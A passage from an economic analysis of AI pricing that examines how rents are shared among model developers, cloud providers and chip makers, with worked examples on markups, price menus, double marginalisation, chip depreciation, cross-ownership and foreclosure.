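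### What the gap between open and closed models contains

If closed models cost ten times as much as open ones with the same benchmark score, it does not follow that their developers' markups are ten times as high. Four things can contribute to the gap, and they multiply:

price gap = quality × size × reliability × relative markup

Quality matters because a closed model may be better than its score suggests. An open model that matches its quality would then cost more to host than the one with the same score. The closed model may also be larger than that better open model and so need more computing per token. Reliability covers the cost of spare capacity, fast responses and customer support. The rest of the price gap is the developer's markup relative to the hosts'. The table splits a tenfold gap under two sets of invented assumptions.

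| Part of the gap | Small cost differences | Large cost differences |
|---|---|---|
| Quality that benchmarks miss | 1.2 | 2 |
| Model size | 1.2 | 2 |
| Reliability and speed | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Relative markup | 6.3 | 1.7 |

Only extra cost reduces the markup. If customers prefer Claude because it writes better code, and writing better code takes no more computing per token, the premium is markup, even if Anthropic has earned it. Anthropic's high inference margin is evidence for the left-hand column. A developer with larger models or lower prices could be closer to the right-hand column.

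### Falling prices and finished tasks

The lowest price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. This does not show that markups fell, because a markup stays the same when price and marginal cost fall in the same proportion. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes three explanations from the journal version: smaller models that do the same work, more efficient hardware and software, and competition. Of the three, only competition reduces markups rather than costs.

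In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 from the lowest available token prices and the number of tokens each model used. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This is slower than the fall in token prices, partly because newer models use more tokens to reason before they answer.

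Gundlach and colleagues then looked at open-weight models alone, reasoning that competition between hosts keeps those prices near cost. If closed prices fall faster than open ones, closed developers' markups are probably falling. For example, if closed prices fell eightfold in a year and open prices sixfold, closed markups would have fallen by a quarter relative to hosts' markups. The researchers found that prices fell slightly faster across all models than across open models alone, but that better algorithms mattered more than competition. The method would mislead if hosts' own markups changed, or if open and closed models became more efficient at different rates.

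Customers kept using the savings to move to better models, so the average price they paid on OpenRouter was fairly stable in 2025. The cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. OpenAI's prices moved in both directions. The company charged $4 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2 for GPT-6 Sol, but introduced GPT-6 Astra at $10.

What customers want is a finished task, and a token is a poor measure of that. If failed attempts are easy to spot and customers simply try again, then

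cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Comparing token prices alone can be misleading, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. Suppose one model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so a finished task costs $2. Another charges $40 per million, uses 40,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, so a finished task costs $1.78, even though its token price is four times as high. MindStudio, a software company, cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which GPT-6 Astra cost about 75% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's tokens cost 150% more.

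Even identical list prices can produce different bills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for Astra. Both companies cut their prices from $10 and $50. But rereading stored text costs $0.40 per million tokens with Astra and $0.20 with Fable. An agent that rereads 10 million tokens, takes in 500,000 new ones and writes 100,000 would cost $12 with Astra and $10 with Fable, before any charge for storing the text. In practice, the two models would also use different numbers of tokens.

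Tasks are also a better unit than tokens for studying demand. If an open model's tokens are one-tenth the price of a closed model's, but it needs twice as many to do the same task, customers pay one-fifth as much for the task. A developer can also raise the price of a task without changing its token prices, by releasing a model that uses more reasoning tokens.

### Menus of prices

The analysis so far assumes that each model has one price, but developers charge different customers different amounts. Economists call this price discrimination when differences in cost do not explain it. Reselling usually limits it, because customers who pay little can sell to those who would pay more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that a customer cannot store or resell a token once a model has processed it. Companies can still resell access. Quora's Poe, for example, gives subscribers a monthly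 budget to spend on many developers' models.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, worked out the most profitable menu for a single seller that does not know how much each customer values its model. Customers have many kinds of task, but under the paper's assumptions one number, θ, sums up how much a customer values the model across all of them. The seller can offer a choice of plans, each with a fixed fee and a price per token, and let customers sort themselves. The best price per token for a customer of type θ is marginal cost multiplied by

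m(θ) = θ / (θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ))

Here F(θ) is the share of customers with a value below θ, and f(θ) is the density of customers at θ. The multiplier is 1 for customers with the highest value, who buy tokens at cost and pay the seller through the fee. It is higher for the others, which makes their plans unattractive to heavy users. The paper's abstract describes markups as higher for more intensive users, but its propositions imply that these users pay a lower markup per token.

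The table uses the paper's own numerical example, in which the seller does best to turn away customers with θ below one third.

| Customer's θ | Token price / marginal cost | Fixed fee | Total payment | Cost of serving | Payment / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 3.3 |
| 2/3 | 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 6.58 | 5.88 | 1.1 |

The seller's best customers each bring in the largest profit, but an economist who saw only the token price would conclude that the seller has no market power over them. Subscriptions are an extreme case, since an extra question costs the customer nothing until they reach the usage limit. Measuring the markup on a subscription requires dividing the customer's total payment by the seller's cost of providing everything the customer uses.

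The revised *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* recommends contracts in which customers commit to spend a certain amount and then draw on it at marginal cost. In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Smolin compares the theory with actual plans, such as Anthropic's subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month. Software developers instead pay a simple price per token, which Smolin takes as a sign that AI companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit.

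That interpretation is doubtful. In the theory, a simple price per token maximises the total value to buyers and seller only if it equals marginal cost, and Anthropic's inference margin suggests that it charges far more than that. Large customers also negotiate discounts that don't appear on price lists.

Public price lists contain menus too. OpenAI sells Astra at half the standard price in one tier and double in another, and takes 30% off for customers who can wait two hours and 40% off for those who can wait eight. Part of the difference reflects cost, because faster answers tie up more hardware, while requests that can wait can run on chips that would otherwise be idle. Cost is a less likely explanation for the price of the fastest tier, which OpenAI has announced will rise from three times the standard rate to six times on 1 March 2027.

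Smolin also predicts how a closed developer should respond to cheap open models. The developer will lose the customers who value AI least and keep those who value it most, so it should cut its mid-range prices to retain the customers in between. OpenAI's prices only partly fit this prediction. The company halved the input prices of its cheaper Sol and Luna models between the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 generations, but with GPT-6.2 it cut the price of Astra, its best model, by a fifth and left Sol's unchanged.

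## How chip makers and cloud companies share in the rents

Anthropic has so far earned little or no rent, even though its customers pay several times what inference costs. One reason is that it spends more than half of its revenue on compute. The cloud companies and chip makers that receive this money have much higher margins than Anthropic.

### One dollar, from the developer to the foundry

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue and 45 cents on everything else, so it lost 3 cents. In the same quarter, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion, a margin of 39%, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). If Anthropic had rented all of its compute from AWS at that margin, AWS would have kept about 23 of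 the 58 cents as operating income.

Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, so about 21 cents goes on servers. If Nvidia receives all of it, Nvidia keeps 14 cents as operating profit, based on its reported operating margin of 67%. Nvidia spends about 5 cents on manufacturing and components. The table assumes that 2 cents of this goes to SK Hynix for memory and 2 cents to TSMC, the foundry that makes the chips. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), and TSMC's was 59% (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*).

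| Seller | Operating margin | Receives (cents) | Pays to the next sellers | Other costs | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | −3% | 100 | 58 | 45 | −3 |
| Cloud (AWS) | 39% | 58 | 21 | 14 | 23 |
| Chip designer (Nvidia) | 67% | 21 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Memory maker (SK Hynix) | 80% | 2 | – | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Foundry (TSMC) | 59% | 2 | – | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The margins and Anthropic's compute spending come from the companies' own results, but the links between the rows are assumptions. AWS's margin covers all its services, and AI compute may earn more or less than the average. Servers contain parts that Nvidia does not make. SK Hynix and TSMC also sell memory and chips for phones and ordinary computers. Anthropic runs partly on Google's chips, from which Nvidia earns nothing.

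The split between memory and manufacturing hardly matters, because even if SK Hynix received all 5 cents, its profit would be only about 4 cents. AWS's margin on AI compute matters much more. If it were 20% instead of 39%, AWS would keep 12 cents and Nvidia 19. AWS keeps more than Nvidia only if that margin is above about 29%.

All three chip makers had higher operating income for the quarter than AWS. Nvidia earned $77.5 billion, SK Hynix $62.8 billion and TSMC about $27 billion, against $17.8 billion for AWS. The difference is mostly due to timing. A cloud company buys a chip once and charges customers for it over several years, so while the industry is growing quickly, chip makers' sales far exceed the rental income those chips have brought in. The cloud companies also bear the risk that demand falls short, because they have already paid for the chips.

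### Double marginalisation

When several sellers in a chain each add a markup, the final price can be higher than a single monopolist would charge. Economists call this double marginalisation, and Joseph Spengler showed it in 1950, as Akimitsu recounts.

Suppose it costs a chip designer $2 to supply a unit of computing, and a cloud company resells it at no further cost. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 10 − P million units. If one firm owned both businesses, its profit in millions of dollars would be (P − 2) × (10 − P), which is greatest at a price of $6.

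If the firms are separate and the designer charges the cloud company w, the cloud company's most profitable price is (10 + w) / 2, and it sells (10 − w) / 2 million units. The designer therefore earns (w − 2) × (10 − w) / 2, which is greatest when w is $6. The cloud company then charges $8.

| | One integrated firm | Two separate firms |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the cloud company | – | $6 |
| Price to customers | $6 | $8 |
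| Units sold | 4 million | 2 million |
| Designer's profit | – | $8 million |
| Cloud company's profit | – | $4 million |
| Joint profit | $16 million | $12 million |

Separation makes customers worse off and costs the two firms a combined $4 million. When the cloud company raises its price, it ignores the $4 that the designer loses on each unit that goes unsold as a result. The firms can avoid the loss without merging if the designer sells at its cost of $2 and charges a fixed fee, say $11 million. The cloud company would then charge $6 and keep $5 million. Competition between cloud companies would also solve the problem, because they would resell at the designer's price of $6. The designer would then collect the whole $16 million.

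The largest AI firms have become more integrated. Frost and colleagues find that the publicly listed American firms among them operated in an average of two of the industry's five layers in the early 2000s, and three to four by the early 2020s. They argue that integration could make these firms more efficient, but cite research suggesting that control of complementary inputs may eventually keep new firms out.

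Double marginalisation matters less during a shortage. If factories in the example can make only 2 million units, customers pay $8 whether or not the firms merge, because at that price they want exactly 2 million. A merger would then change who gets the profit but not what customers pay, at least until capacity grows.

### How far a price rise travels

A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost, θ, but the price customers pay also depends on how each seller along the chain sets its markup. Suppose the price of memory doubles, adding 2 cents to the cost of supplying the compute that Anthropic buys for a dollar. If Nvidia and AWS pass on only the extra cost, Anthropic pays 2 cents more. If each keeps its percentage margin, Nvidia's markup multiplies the 2 cents by about 4 and AWS's multiplies the result by about 1.6, so Anthropic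 pays 13 cents more. In the example of two monopolists, the sellers absorb most of an increase, because when the chip designer's cost rises by $1, it charges the cloud company only 50 cents more, and the cloud company charges customers only 25 cents more.

Nvidia may be about to absorb an increase in its costs. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to about 71.5% next quarter, which would happen if its costs per chip rose by about 13% and its prices stayed the same. However, a price cut of about 12% with no change in costs would have the same effect.

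A small cost share limits the damage to buyers but also makes it easier for a monopolist to raise its price. If buyers cannot substitute another input, the price elasticity of demand for the input equals its cost share, θ, times the elasticity for the final product. With a θ of 2% and a final elasticity of 2, doubling the input's price would reduce the quantity sold by only about 4%.

Electricity is the largest operating cost of running a model but, as Akimitsu notes, a small part of the total cost once hardware is included. Higher electricity prices therefore have a limited effect on the cost of compute. Connecting to the grid is a bigger obstacle. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for a connection, so owners of sites that already have power can earn a rent.

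### The rent on a rented chip

AWS's operating profit is not all rent, because it also has to cover the cost of its capital. At the third-quarter rate, AWS earns $71 billion a year, which would be a 10% return on $712 billion. Amazon as a whole spent $128 billion on capital in 2025 and expects to spend $220 billion in 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results but delivers strong cloud*). AWS therefore probably earns more than 10% on its capital, if its accounts write off equipment at the right speed.

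A more direct method is to compare what a chip earns per hour with what it costs to own, which economists call the user cost of capital. If a chip and its share of the server cost K, investors require a return of r, and the chip lasts L years, then

annual cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L) + power + building and staff

The first term is the equal yearly payment that covers interest and the chip's loss of value. The figures below are invented. The chip costs $40,000, investors require a 10% return, and customers rent it for 7,000 hours a year (80% of the time) at $3 an hour.

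| Per year, rounded | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | $13,300 | $6,700 |
| Interest | $2,800 | $2,500 |
| Power | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Building and staff | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| **Total cost** | **$21,100** | **$14,200** |
| Cost per rented hour | $3.01 | $2.03 |
| Rent per hour at a price of $3 | about zero | $0.97 |

A price of $3 an hour includes no rent if the chip lasts three years, but about one-third of it is rent if the chip lasts six. The assumed lifetime matters more than any plausible error in the cost of power, since doubling that cost would add only 21 cents an hour.

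Newer chips also make older ones less valuable, so a constant rental price is unrealistic. If the price falls by 25% a year, the owner of a six-year chip must charge $3.43 an hour in the first year to break even. A chip that works for six years can therefore need a higher starting price than one that earns a steady income for three. Rent depends on how quickly a chip's earning power falls, whether because it breaks down or because newer chips lower its price.

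Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, put the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, while large technology companies assume five or six in their accounts. For physical wear, the paper relies on an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heavily used chips last one to two years, and three at most. For obsolescence, it notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times faster than the H100, which came out two years earlier.

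The second argument is stronger than the first, but it does not show that an H100 is worthless after three years. Its owner will keep renting it out as long as the income exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. Still, even a moderate error could matter. If the cloud company in the table of the dollar wrote off its servers over six years and they lasted only three, its yearly server cost would double from 21 to about 43 cents. The increase would eliminate nearly all of its 23 cents of profit.

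### Scarcity and lasting market power

The rent earned on each hour of chip time could come from market power or from a shortage. When demand exceeds fixed capacity, the price rises until enough buyers drop out, and the excess over cost is a scarcity rent. This rent disappears once capacity catches up, unless sellers limit their own output or stop rivals from expanding.

Memory looks like a case of scarcity. SK Hynix's revenue rose by 328% in a year and its operating profit by 632%, which implies that its costs rose by only about 63% and its margin went from 47% to 80%. If costs roughly follow output, most of the extra revenue came from higher prices or a switch to more expensive products. The company said that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*), and it plans to invest much more in 2027. A monopolist restricting output to raise prices would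 have idle capacity or little interest in building more.

Some of SK Hynix's rent could outlast the memory shortage, which the company expects to continue through 2030. It has long-term contracts with 14 large customers, usually for five years, with deposits and agreed price ranges. These contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and their minimum prices could protect its profits if demand weakens. The memory industry has long gone through booms and busts, and Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, says only that this pattern is giving way "for now".

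Nvidia's margins look more like a result of lasting market power than of scarcity, since they have hardly moved while its revenue has multiplied. A price that depended mainly on scarcity would normally have moved more. But Nvidia may also be charging less than the market would bear to keep its customers loyal, in which case some of the scarcity rent goes to the cloud companies that get its chips.

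AWS shows signs of both market power and scarcity. Its operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year, so most of that margin predates the latest surge in demand. Meanwhile, Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. Anthropic's costly purchases of short-term compute are further evidence of scarcity.

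Rental prices over time would help to separate the two causes. If a GB200 does four times as much work per hour as an H100, a customer who could get either should pay at most a quarter as much for the H100. A customer who pays half as much is paying extra for a chip that is available. As supply catches up with demand, the H100's price should fall towards a quarter of the GB200's. If both chips still rent for far more than they cost to own, scarcity is no longer a good explanation.

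### Chips that do not come from Nvidia

The best test of Nvidia's market power is whether customers can do without its chips. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These companies are the best able to design their own chips, and Google and Amazon already do.

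Amazon says its own chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter, as 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. These savings equal about 4% of AWS's sales and include those from Graviton, a general-purpose processor, as well as Trainium, an AI chip. Customers' spending commitments for the two chips have grown more than twentyfold in a year. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027.

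Google threatens Nvidia more by selling its chips to outsiders than by using them in-house. As long as Google kept its chips in its own data centres, anyone who wanted them had to become a Google cloud customer. OpenAI's plan to buy them and Oracle's agreement to offer them give other companies an alternative to Nvidia. If these sales grow and Nvidia's margin falls while chips are still scarce, that would be good evidence that its earlier margin reflected market power. Nvidia expects its margin to fall next quarter, which would fit this explanation, but higher memory prices could also explain it.

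Competition in chip design would not necessarily make compute much cheaper. During a shortage, Google or Amazon can charge the market price and keep the margin that Nvidia would have earned. New chip designs still need memory and advanced manufacturing, so the memory makers and TSMC could gain some of what Nvidia loses. But TSMC's gross margin fell from the previous quarter as it shipped more chips made with its new 2-nanometre process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

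### Three accounts of where the rents settle

Akimitsu sees power in upstream bottlenecks, because a company or country that controls an input nobody else can supply also controls what others make with it. Current margins broadly support this account, since SK Hynix, Nvidia and TSMC all have much higher margins than AWS or Anthropic. But rents do not follow concentration closely. TSMC's market is far more concentrated than the memory market, yet its margin is lower. A supplier can also have the power to stop production without earning much rent. China's near-monopoly of gallium gives it political leverage, but gallium sales are a tiny part of the industry's revenue.

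Kshirsagar and Chen expect the advantage to end up in applications, where AI becomes part of a customer's daily work. A company that adopts a model spends months connecting it to its systems, writing and testing instructions, training staff and obtaining security approvals. They expect these switching costs to remain even as models become interchangeable. They argue that partnerships such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic use the next few years to sign up customers cheaply, helped by accounting that understates the cost of chips, and that these customers are already tied in when the true costs emerge.

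They add that a crash would not help newcomers much. After the telecoms bust of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived cables cheaply, but AI chips from a failed data centre would soon be obsolete.

The accounting part of this argument is weak. Slow depreciation raises reported profit without changing how much cash a company spends, which investors can see. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, and its shares fell 7% after it reported results. The prediction that models would stop improving has also fared badly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, so customers evidently still pay for better ones.

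Switching costs are harder to dismiss, because a customer can move to a newer model and stay with the same developer. Cloud companies may benefit from these costs more than developers do. Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers access to many developers' models, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years, with most companies using several. If he is right, a customer could change models freely while still being tied to Bedrock, though Jassy has an obvious interest in that outcome.

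The remaining possibility is that model developers keep the rents. Anthropic's high inference margin and growing share of business spending support this explanation. For the margin to become rent, revenue has to grow faster than training costs, and compute has to become cheaper without rivals forcing Anthropic to pass on the savings. An end to the chip shortage would therefore be a useful test, because cheaper compute will raise developers' profits unless strong competition between models leads to lower prices for customers instead.

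### What AI prices do to the countries that pay them

How these rents affect a whole economy depends partly on whether its own residents receive them. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier charges each firm an access fee φ, plus a usage fee for each unit it produces. Firms that adopt AI no longer need some kinds of workers, who move to another sector and push down wages there. The country's welfare with AI, relative to its welfare without it, is

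(m₀ / m₁)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the cost of making one more unit without and with AI, and Y₀ and Y₁ are national income. F is a firm's other fixed cost, α is the share of household spending that goes to the sector using AI, and σ measures how easily customers switch between its firms. The first term is the gain from lower costs. The second is the loss of variety when access fees keep firms out of the market, and the third is the change in income, including the effect of fees paid abroad.

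Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.4 and σ is 3. If AI is cheap, halves the cost of production and raises income by 2%, welfare rises by 35%. Suppose instead that high usage fees leave costs only 10% lower, the access fee is half of F, and income falls by 8%. These changes multiply welfare by 1.04, 0.92 and 0.92 respectively, so it falls by about 12%. Firms may still adopt AI, because no firm considers how its adoption affects wages or the money leaving the country.

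Workers who have lost income to AI can also face higher prices when AI becomes more expensive. In standard trade models, a higher price for a labour-saving technology helps the workers it replaces, because firms go back to hiring them. In this model, a firm either adopts AI or does not. Once it has adopted, a moderate rise in the price of AI makes its products more expensive without bringing the jobs back.

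Capping only one of the two fees may not help. Suppose that a firm could make a unit for $10 without AI, and that with AI it would still need $4 of skilled labour. With no access fee, it will accept a usage fee of up to $6. If the access fee is half of F, the most it will accept is

$10 × (1 / 1.5)^(1/2) − $4 = $4.16

If wages are held fixed, a supplier whose usage fee is capped at $4.16 could still add an access fee without deterring the firm from adopting AI. Athey and Scott Morton therefore argue for regulating both fees and for policies that help displaced workers find productive jobs, though they warn that cutting rents too far could weaken the incentive to develop AI.

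The model assumes a single supplier, so its warnings are too strong for today's market, in which several developers compete and customers can also choose open-weight models. The authors also expect open models to restrain prices. Regulators face a further difficulty because each dollar spent on AI is split among layers of the supply chain. Most importing countries can regulate what developers charge their residents but not what Nvidia charges a cloud company in the United States. A price cap would therefore fall first on developers, which currently keep the least. South Korea and Taiwan are better placed than most buyers of AI because part of what they pay comes back to them through SK Hynix and TSMC.

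## Ownership stakes, exclusive contracts and control of inputs

Money paid to Anthropic passes through companies that keep separate accounts but are not independent of one another. Amazon sells compute to Anthropic and also owns part of it, so a discount on compute lowers Amazon's cloud profit but raises the value of its stake. Concentration indices also omit such links, because they treat Google and Anthropic as unconnected rivals. Market shares and margins don't show whether a supplier could hold back a competitor by giving it worse access to an input.

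### Who owns and supplies whom

The table shows Anthropic's largest ties. The terms come mainly from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) gives the value of Amazon's stake, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments.

| Company | What it supplies | Investment or loan | What Anthropic has agreed to pay |
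|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud, Trainium chips | Stake valued at $238.7 billion; up to $15 billion more | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | Cloud, TPU chips | $10 billion in 2026, besides earlier stakes; up to $20 billion more | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Cloud | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 |
| SpaceX | Compute on Nvidia chips | – | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 |
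| Broadcom | Leased chips | Up to $42 billion in loans | Rent on the chips |
| Nvidia | Chips, through cloud companies | Up to $10 billion | – |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, since each sells its own AI products. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, competes with Anthropic too, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. In May 2026, SpaceX's computing contract with Anthropic was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion.

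OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft held about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI also committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have therefore all backed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some of the suppliers' money depends on what Anthropic buys. Amazon will release its further $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Broadcom's loans cover only the rent on chips it leases to Anthropic, which receives no cash, and Broadcom normally adds interest of 9% a year to the debt, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). At that rate, $1 of rent would become $1.56 of debt in five years. Such financing can let suppliers sell more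 than their customers could afford from their own revenue.

Amazon's agreement limits its shareholding in Anthropic to 12%, but its financial interest is larger because it also holds convertible notes. Amazon's per-share valuations, as given by Cape Fear Advisors, imply that its shares and notes together represent about 3.5 billion shares. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Anthropic 2026), or $58.90 a share, which implies about 16.4 billion shares in total. Amazon therefore has a claim to roughly a fifth of the company. If a dollar off Anthropic's cloud bill makes Anthropic worth a dollar more, Amazon's stake gains about 20 cents, so the discount costs Amazon about 80 cents.

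### An index that counts ownership

Economists have adapted the HHI to include such stakes. Suppose company A owns a fraction β of its rival B but has no votes. If A raises its price, some of its customers move to B, and A gets back a fraction β of the profit B makes on them. Under Cournot competition, with the market shares s as fractions of 1 and a market elasticity of ε,

L_A = (s_A + β × s_B) / ε

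When one firm owns a fraction β of a rival, the stake adds β × s_A × s_B to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), where s_A and s_B are the two firms' market shares in percent. In 2025 Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models and Google had 21%. Google's agreement limits its stake in Anthropic to 14.99%. A stake of that size would add about 126 points to an HHI of at least 2,770, and this increase is above the 100-point threshold that US agencies apply to full mergers.

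*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), by Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop, also covers investors who own shares in several rivals. The adjusted index is

MHHI = sum over all pairs of firms j and k of w_jk × s_j × s_k

where w_jk is the weight that firm j's managers give to a dollar of firm k's profit, relative to a dollar of their own firm's profit (so w_jj is 1). If β_ik is investor i's share of firm k's profit and γ_ij is investor i's share of control over firm j, then

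w_jk = (sum over i of γ_ij × β_ik) / (sum over i of γ_ij × β_ij)

Suppose two rivals each have half of a market, and one investor owns 20% of both. The ordinary HHI is 5,000. The HHI adjusted for common ownership depends on who else owns the firms and who votes.

| The investor's 20% stakes | Weight on the rival's profit | Adjusted index | Markup at an elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have no votes | 0 | 5,000 | 1.33 |
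| Have votes, but a different founder owns 40% of each firm | 0.2 | 6,000 | 1.43 |
| Have votes, and all the other owners are tiny | 1 | 10,000 | 2.00 |

In the last case the formula implies a complete monopoly, although the investor owns only a fifth of each firm. This is because the formula assigns control in proportion to shares, and thousands of tiny owners have almost no weight once their shares are squared.

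Anthropic's structure is closest to the first case. Its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, while a company owned by Anthropic's co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust elects a majority of the board. On this measure, Amazon's and Google's stakes should not affect Anthropic's own prices. Google's stake could still lead it to compete less aggressively against Anthropic, because Google shares in the profit on any customer it loses to Anthropic. Voting power also doesn't reflect a supplier's influence over a customer that relies on it for chips and its next loan.

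Economists disagree about whether the adjusted index predicts prices. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that large investment funds' ownership of shares in competing airlines raised US ticket prices by 3% to 7% on average. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline evidence in 2022 and concluded that the market shares in the index explained the result, not the ownership. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with each company ignoring its rivals' profits than with each taking them into account.

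The critics have the stronger argument about the index itself, because anything that makes an airline popular on a route can raise both its market share and its prices. However, the evidence from airlines and cereals applies imperfectly to AI, because the disputed cases involve funds that own a few percent of many companies, whereas Amazon has a claim to about a fifth of Anthropic and knows in detail what Anthropic buys. The adjusted index is a reasonable way to find ownership ties worth investigating, but it is a poor way to forecast token prices.

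### When worse access pays

Foreclosure means using an input or a sales channel to shut out or weaken rivals. It is profitable when the firm gains more profit from the customers it wins than it loses by selling less of the input.

Suppose a cloud company runs its own chatbot and also sells compute to a rival whose chatbot has 100 customers. It earns $4 on compute for each of the rival's customers and $10 for each customer of its own chatbot. If it slows the rival's service, 20 of the rival's customers leave.

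| What happens next | Profit from customers won | Compute profit lost | Loss on its stake | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the 20 switch to its own chatbot | $100 | $80 | – | $20 |
| Only 30% of the 20 switch | $60 | $80 | – | −$20 |
| Half switch, and it owns 20% of the rival | $100 | $80 | $40 | −$20 |
| Half switch, and another buyer takes the spare compute | $100 | – | – | $100 |
| Half switch, and the rival moves to another cloud | $100 | $400 | – | −$300 |

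The third row assumes that the rival also earned $10 per customer. Without a stake, the supplier profits from slowing the service if more than 40% ($4 / $10) of departing customers switch to its chatbot. A stake makes foreclosing that rival less attractive, but it does not protect other developers who use the same cloud. A compute shortage lowers the cost of foreclosure because the supplier can sell the unused compute to someone else.

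SpaceX's contract with Anthropic illustrates these incentives. Cape Fear Advisors put its yearly value at 63% of SpaceX's revenue, so dropping Anthropic to help xAI would be very costly if the chips then stood idle. But while compute is scarce, SpaceX could probably rent the chips to another customer or train its own models on them. From early 2027, either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

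### A model with one dominant supplier

*The Inference Bottleneck* applies the same trade-off to developers that sell access to their models. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, competes with programming tools such as Cursor that run on Anthropic's models. In the paper's model, a single supplier chooses the quality of service (speed, reliability, limits and features) for its own application and for its rivals' applications. It gives its own application better service if

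α × m × s_U × (1 − s_U + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from attracting customers with better service, where α is the share of an application's quality that depends on inference, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, s_U is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue that worse service puts at risk, where p is the price rivals pay for access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η is the percentage by which entry rises when service improves by 1%, and q is the quality that rivals receive.

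A supplier therefore has the strongest incentive to discriminate when it earns a lot from its own application and little from selling access. The left side also includes the ordinary benefit the supplier gets from improving its own product, so a gap in service does not prove that it made its rivals' service worse.

The paper's conclusions depend heavily on its assumption of a single supplier. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that many customers build their software around one model and cannot easily leave. It acknowledges that a supplier has less incentive to discriminate where routing software lets customers switch, as on OpenRouter. With several strong developers, a tool maker that gets poor service from Anthropic can move to OpenAI or Google, as in the last row of the table above.

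The paper's estimates for individual companies are much less convincing than its general argument. It assigns Google an α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals. With those values the left side cannot exceed 0.084, whatever Google's market share. The predicted gap in service is at most the left side minus the right, yet the paper reports a gap of 0.27. It calls its figures illustrative, but they do not follow from its formula.

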